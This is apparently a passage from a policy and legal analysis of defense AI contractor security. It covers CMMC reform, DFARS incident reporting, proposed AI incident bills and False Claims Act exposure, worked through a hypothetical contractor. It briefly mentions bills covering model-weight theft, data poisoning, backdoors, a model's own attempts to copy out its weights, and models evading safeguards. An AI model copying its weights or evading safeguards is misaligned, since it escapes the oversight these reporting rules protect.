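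Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon's request for industry feedback drew over 1,100 responses totaling more than 10,000 pages, and that Davies said more than half supported the pause and some reform. The specific complaints give less support to the case for pausing. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, in which companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and not knowing which information to protect, and some also named assessors' fees. Hive Systems sells compliance services, but its account relies on reporting by Federal News Network and is consistent with the cost figures.

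Davies also objects that CMMC checks a company at one moment while threats keep changing. This criticism is strong for AI, because Pellworth may change its libraries, data and model every week. But a self-assessment every three years has the same weakness, and nobody independent reviews it. Clearer CUI markings and narrower system boundaries would save companies more than the pause does and keep the outside check.

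### What may replace Phase II, and what it means for Section 1513

A task force had until mid-September to recommend changes. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the quicker steps include better CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer rules on which systems are covered. Others would recognize work done under different security frameworks, change the deadlines for fixing gaps, or move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II for a narrower group of companies. The Pentagon hadn't adopted any of these steps by the end of October.

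The Cyber AB supports cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations in the CMMC program, but defends the use of private assessors. Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). When reporters asked in July whether the program might be cancelled, officials declined to rule it out, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

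The outcome matters for the Section 1513 AI security framework, which is meant to build on CMMC. If the Pentagon attached the framework to CMMC as it stands, Pellworth would grade itself on how well it protects weights and detects poisoning. Few companies have the staff to judge that honestly, and some would have a strong reason not to. Cancelling CMMC wouldn't repeal Section 1513, but the Pentagon would need another way to check compliance before it could enforce much.

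The framework's top tier could use government assessors from the start. The shortage of assessors would matter less than it does for CMMC because the tier would cover far fewer companies. The Pentagon may also need the framework soon to help secure its use of new AI models. The House Armed Services Committee's May draft of the next defense bill would have the Pentagon deploy these models within 30 days of public release and would rely partly on the Section 1513 framework to keep that process secure.

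### Reporting within 72 hours

DFARS 252.204-7012 defines a cyber incident as action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or its information, or that has an actual or potential adverse effect on either. Pellworth must respond when it discovers an incident affecting covered defense information or a system that holds it. (The duty also covers incidents that disrupt work the contract designates as operationally critical support.) It then has to:

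1. look for compromised computers, accounts and data;
2. report to the Pentagon through an online portal within 72 hours of discovery;
3. send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center;
4. preserve images of the affected systems, and relevant network records, for at least 90 days after the report;
5. give investigators access to further information or equipment if they ask.

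The portal requires a special digital certificate, which Pellworth should get before it has an incident to report. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out that the 72-hour deadline and the flow-down to subcontractors still apply despite the CMMC suspension. If someone breaks into the labeling firm's systems, the firm reports directly to the Pentagon and gives Pellworth the report number. GSA's clause for language models has its own 72-hour deadline and different recipients, so a contractor working under both clauses would have to send two sets of notices.

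An image is a complete copy of a disk, including deleted files. An office laptop is easy to copy, but the checkpoints from a full retraining of Pellworth's model could fill 168 terabytes. Copying them at ten gigabits per second would take more than 37 hours, while the checkpoints from training an adapter would take less than half an hour. Pellworth would also have to immediately switch off any automatic deletion of checkpoints and logs. Engineers should disconnect an affected server from the network but leave it running until an investigator has captured its memory, because a restart could erase the only trace of the intruder's program.

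Companies sometimes hesitate to report incidents because they fear that a report amounts to an admission of fault. The DFARS tells contracting officers not to treat a report by itself as proof of inadequate security, but a report may still prompt them to look more closely at the company's score.

### Three incidents at Pellworth

The clause covers conventional break-ins well. It is harder to apply when someone attacks a model without breaking into a protected system, or when the information that leaks isn't CUI.

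| Incident | Clearly reportable | Doubtful, or not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | An intruder copies an adapter that the Navy has marked CUI | An intruder copies the commercial model from the ordinary company network |
| Poisoned training data | An intruder changes captions on the training cluster | An annotator writes false captions, or a public photograph is already poisoned when it arrives |
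| Prompt leak | An outsider breaks in and reads prompts containing CUI | Daily usage totals leak, but no prompts |

If the adapter's weights are stolen and the Navy hasn't decided whether the adapter is CUI, Pellworth's duty to report the theft may depend on what else the repository holds. Pellworth must report an intrusion into a system that holds other CUI, whatever the adapter's status. If the repository holds only weights, Pellworth could argue that the clause doesn't apply, but it would be foolish to rely on that argument after stating in its security plan that it protects the weights as CUI.

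The theft of the commercial model from the ordinary network probably requires no report to the Pentagon, because that network holds no covered defense information and the FCI clause has no reporting duty. The Navy might never learn that someone has the model its service depends on. If an employee walks out with the adapter on a drive, the duty to report is less clear, because the reporting clause's definition of a cyber incident refers to action through computer networks. But its definition of a compromise includes copying information to unauthorized media, so Pellworth should report the theft.

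**Poisoned data.** A dishonest annotator can damage the Navy's data by using a valid login to do an assigned job badly, but it is debatable whether this is an action "through" a network or a breach of any security policy. A photograph that someone poisoned on a public website raises a similar doubt, because the attack took place on a system unrelated to the contract.

It is also unclear when the 72 hours start. A reviewer might find one odd caption on Monday, ten more on Thursday and proof of a pattern two weeks later. Because the definition includes potential harm, Pellworth should start counting when it has good reason to suspect deliberate tampering, and correct the report later if the suspicion proves wrong.

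**Prompt leak.** A separate clause for the inference service, DFARS 252.239-7010, requires Pellworth to report every cyber incident related to the cloud service. A flaw that showed analysts' prompts to another customer would almost certainly qualify. The case of the engineer who pastes CUI captions into a public chatbot is less clear, because there is no attacker. But compromise includes unintentional disclosure to unauthorized people, and the engineer sent the captions over a network, so the safer reading is that Pellworth must report it. The CUI clause probably doesn't cover a leak of daily usage totals, which carry no CUI marking, though a broad reading of the cloud clause might.

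The Navy could remove most of these doubts by listing the events in Pellworth's contract. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced in June, already defines such events. Its definition covers the theft of model weights, including a model's own attempts to copy them out; the poisoning of training data, fine-tuning data, checkpoints and the documents a model searches; and the discovery of a backdoor. The bill would apply only to suppliers of frontier models that the Secretary designates, so it might not cover Pellworth, but the Navy could still borrow its wording.

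### Two proposals for reporting AI incidents

In May, the House Armed Services Committee proposed, in Section 1501 of its draft, a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses and cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse in realistic conditions. Pellworth's model could therefore cause a reportable incident by captioning warships as trawlers, even if nobody had attacked it.

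The proposal emphasizes learning from mistakes. Contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without facing a contract penalty for the report alone. An official would sort reports by whether they needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system. The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours. It also defines an incident by what an AI system does, so quietly copying a model's weights might not count as one, though the weakness that let the thief in could count as a vulnerability.

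Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version of the defense bill on December 8. Congress hasn't enacted either, and negotiators often drop or renumber sections, so contractors should confirm that the program is in the final act before planning around it.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, the October bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand on the largest AI contractors, isn't law either. Besides the 72-hour deadline for stolen weights, Vincent describes a seven-day deadline for reporting material vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior. The seven days begin when the company discovers that the problem is material, which gives it some control over the deadline. The bill would also require companies to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without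 being prompted.

In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered a milder proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats for AI contractors of any size, covering staff vetting, access and monitoring. The guidance would be expressly voluntary.

### When a false score becomes a false claim

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim, from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who affirms a score without reading the assessment could be liable. Employees, such as an engineer who warned that checkpoints were unencrypted, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

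Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites two settlements, including one in which MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025. The company had reported a score of 104. A consultant later told it that the real score was −142, but it took almost a year to correct the figure, and by then the government had served a subpoena. The case also involved an outside email provider that didn't meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard, which is much the same mistake as giving CUI to an unapproved chatbot.

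Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000 the same year. The government alleged that a university laboratory had worked without required antivirus software, and that the university had posted a score of 98 for an environment that didn't match any real system holding the protected data. Pellworth could make a similar error by scoring only its training cluster and leaving out the temporary storage that holds the checkpoints.

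Hive Systems concludes that liability comes from the false certification, whether or not a breach follows. Settlements can't establish that because they aren't court rulings, but they show that the Justice Department will pursue a company over its score and controls without showing that anyone stole data. If the Navy paid Pellworth $3 million relying on a false score, and a court treated all of it as a loss, the company would owe $9 million before penalties. Pellworth would argue that the Navy received a working model and lost much less.

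In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a company's liability depends on what it believed when it made the claim, not on a reasonable interpretation its lawyer finds afterward. If Pellworth's engineers think the adapter is CUI and its executives leave it out of the assessment to improve the score, the unsettled status of weights won't help much. A dated letter asking the Navy to decide whether the adapter is CUI would be far better evidence of good faith.

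McGuireWoods thinks the CMMC suspension left the risk under the False Claims Act unchanged, while Ramish and Prince think it may have increased the risk. The law is the same, but Ramish and Prince have the better argument about practice. An outside assessor might have found an honest mistake before the company affirmed its compliance. Now a government investigator could be the first independent person to read Pellworth's assessment.

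### Losing the contract or the authorization

A contracting officer can act much sooner than a court. The officer can withhold some payments, decline to extend the contract or terminate it for default, usually after giving Pellworth at least ten days to fix the problem. After a default, Pellworth may have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. Other agencies would see the termination when they considered Pellworth for new work. In serious cases, the government can bar a company from federal contracts for several years. A lapsed CMMC status has a narrower effect, because it makes the company ineligible for new awards that require that status.

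The quickest sanction against the inference service is the loss of its authorization to operate. The Navy official who accepted the risk can withdraw that acceptance without proving that Pellworth broke the contract, and the service must then stop. Pellworth could also lose its service through no fault of its own if the Defense Information Systems Agency withdraws the cloud host's provisional authorization. The government can also suspend a company's facility clearance, which would end the classified simulator tests.

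Withdrawing an authorization also takes the service away from the analysts who use it, so officials often prefer to attach conditions. For example, the Navy might let the imagery service continue without its search tool while Pellworth repairs the filter that hides restricted pictures. Pellworth is more likely to get such terms if it reports the problem itself and has a tested, signed copy of an earlier version ready to run.
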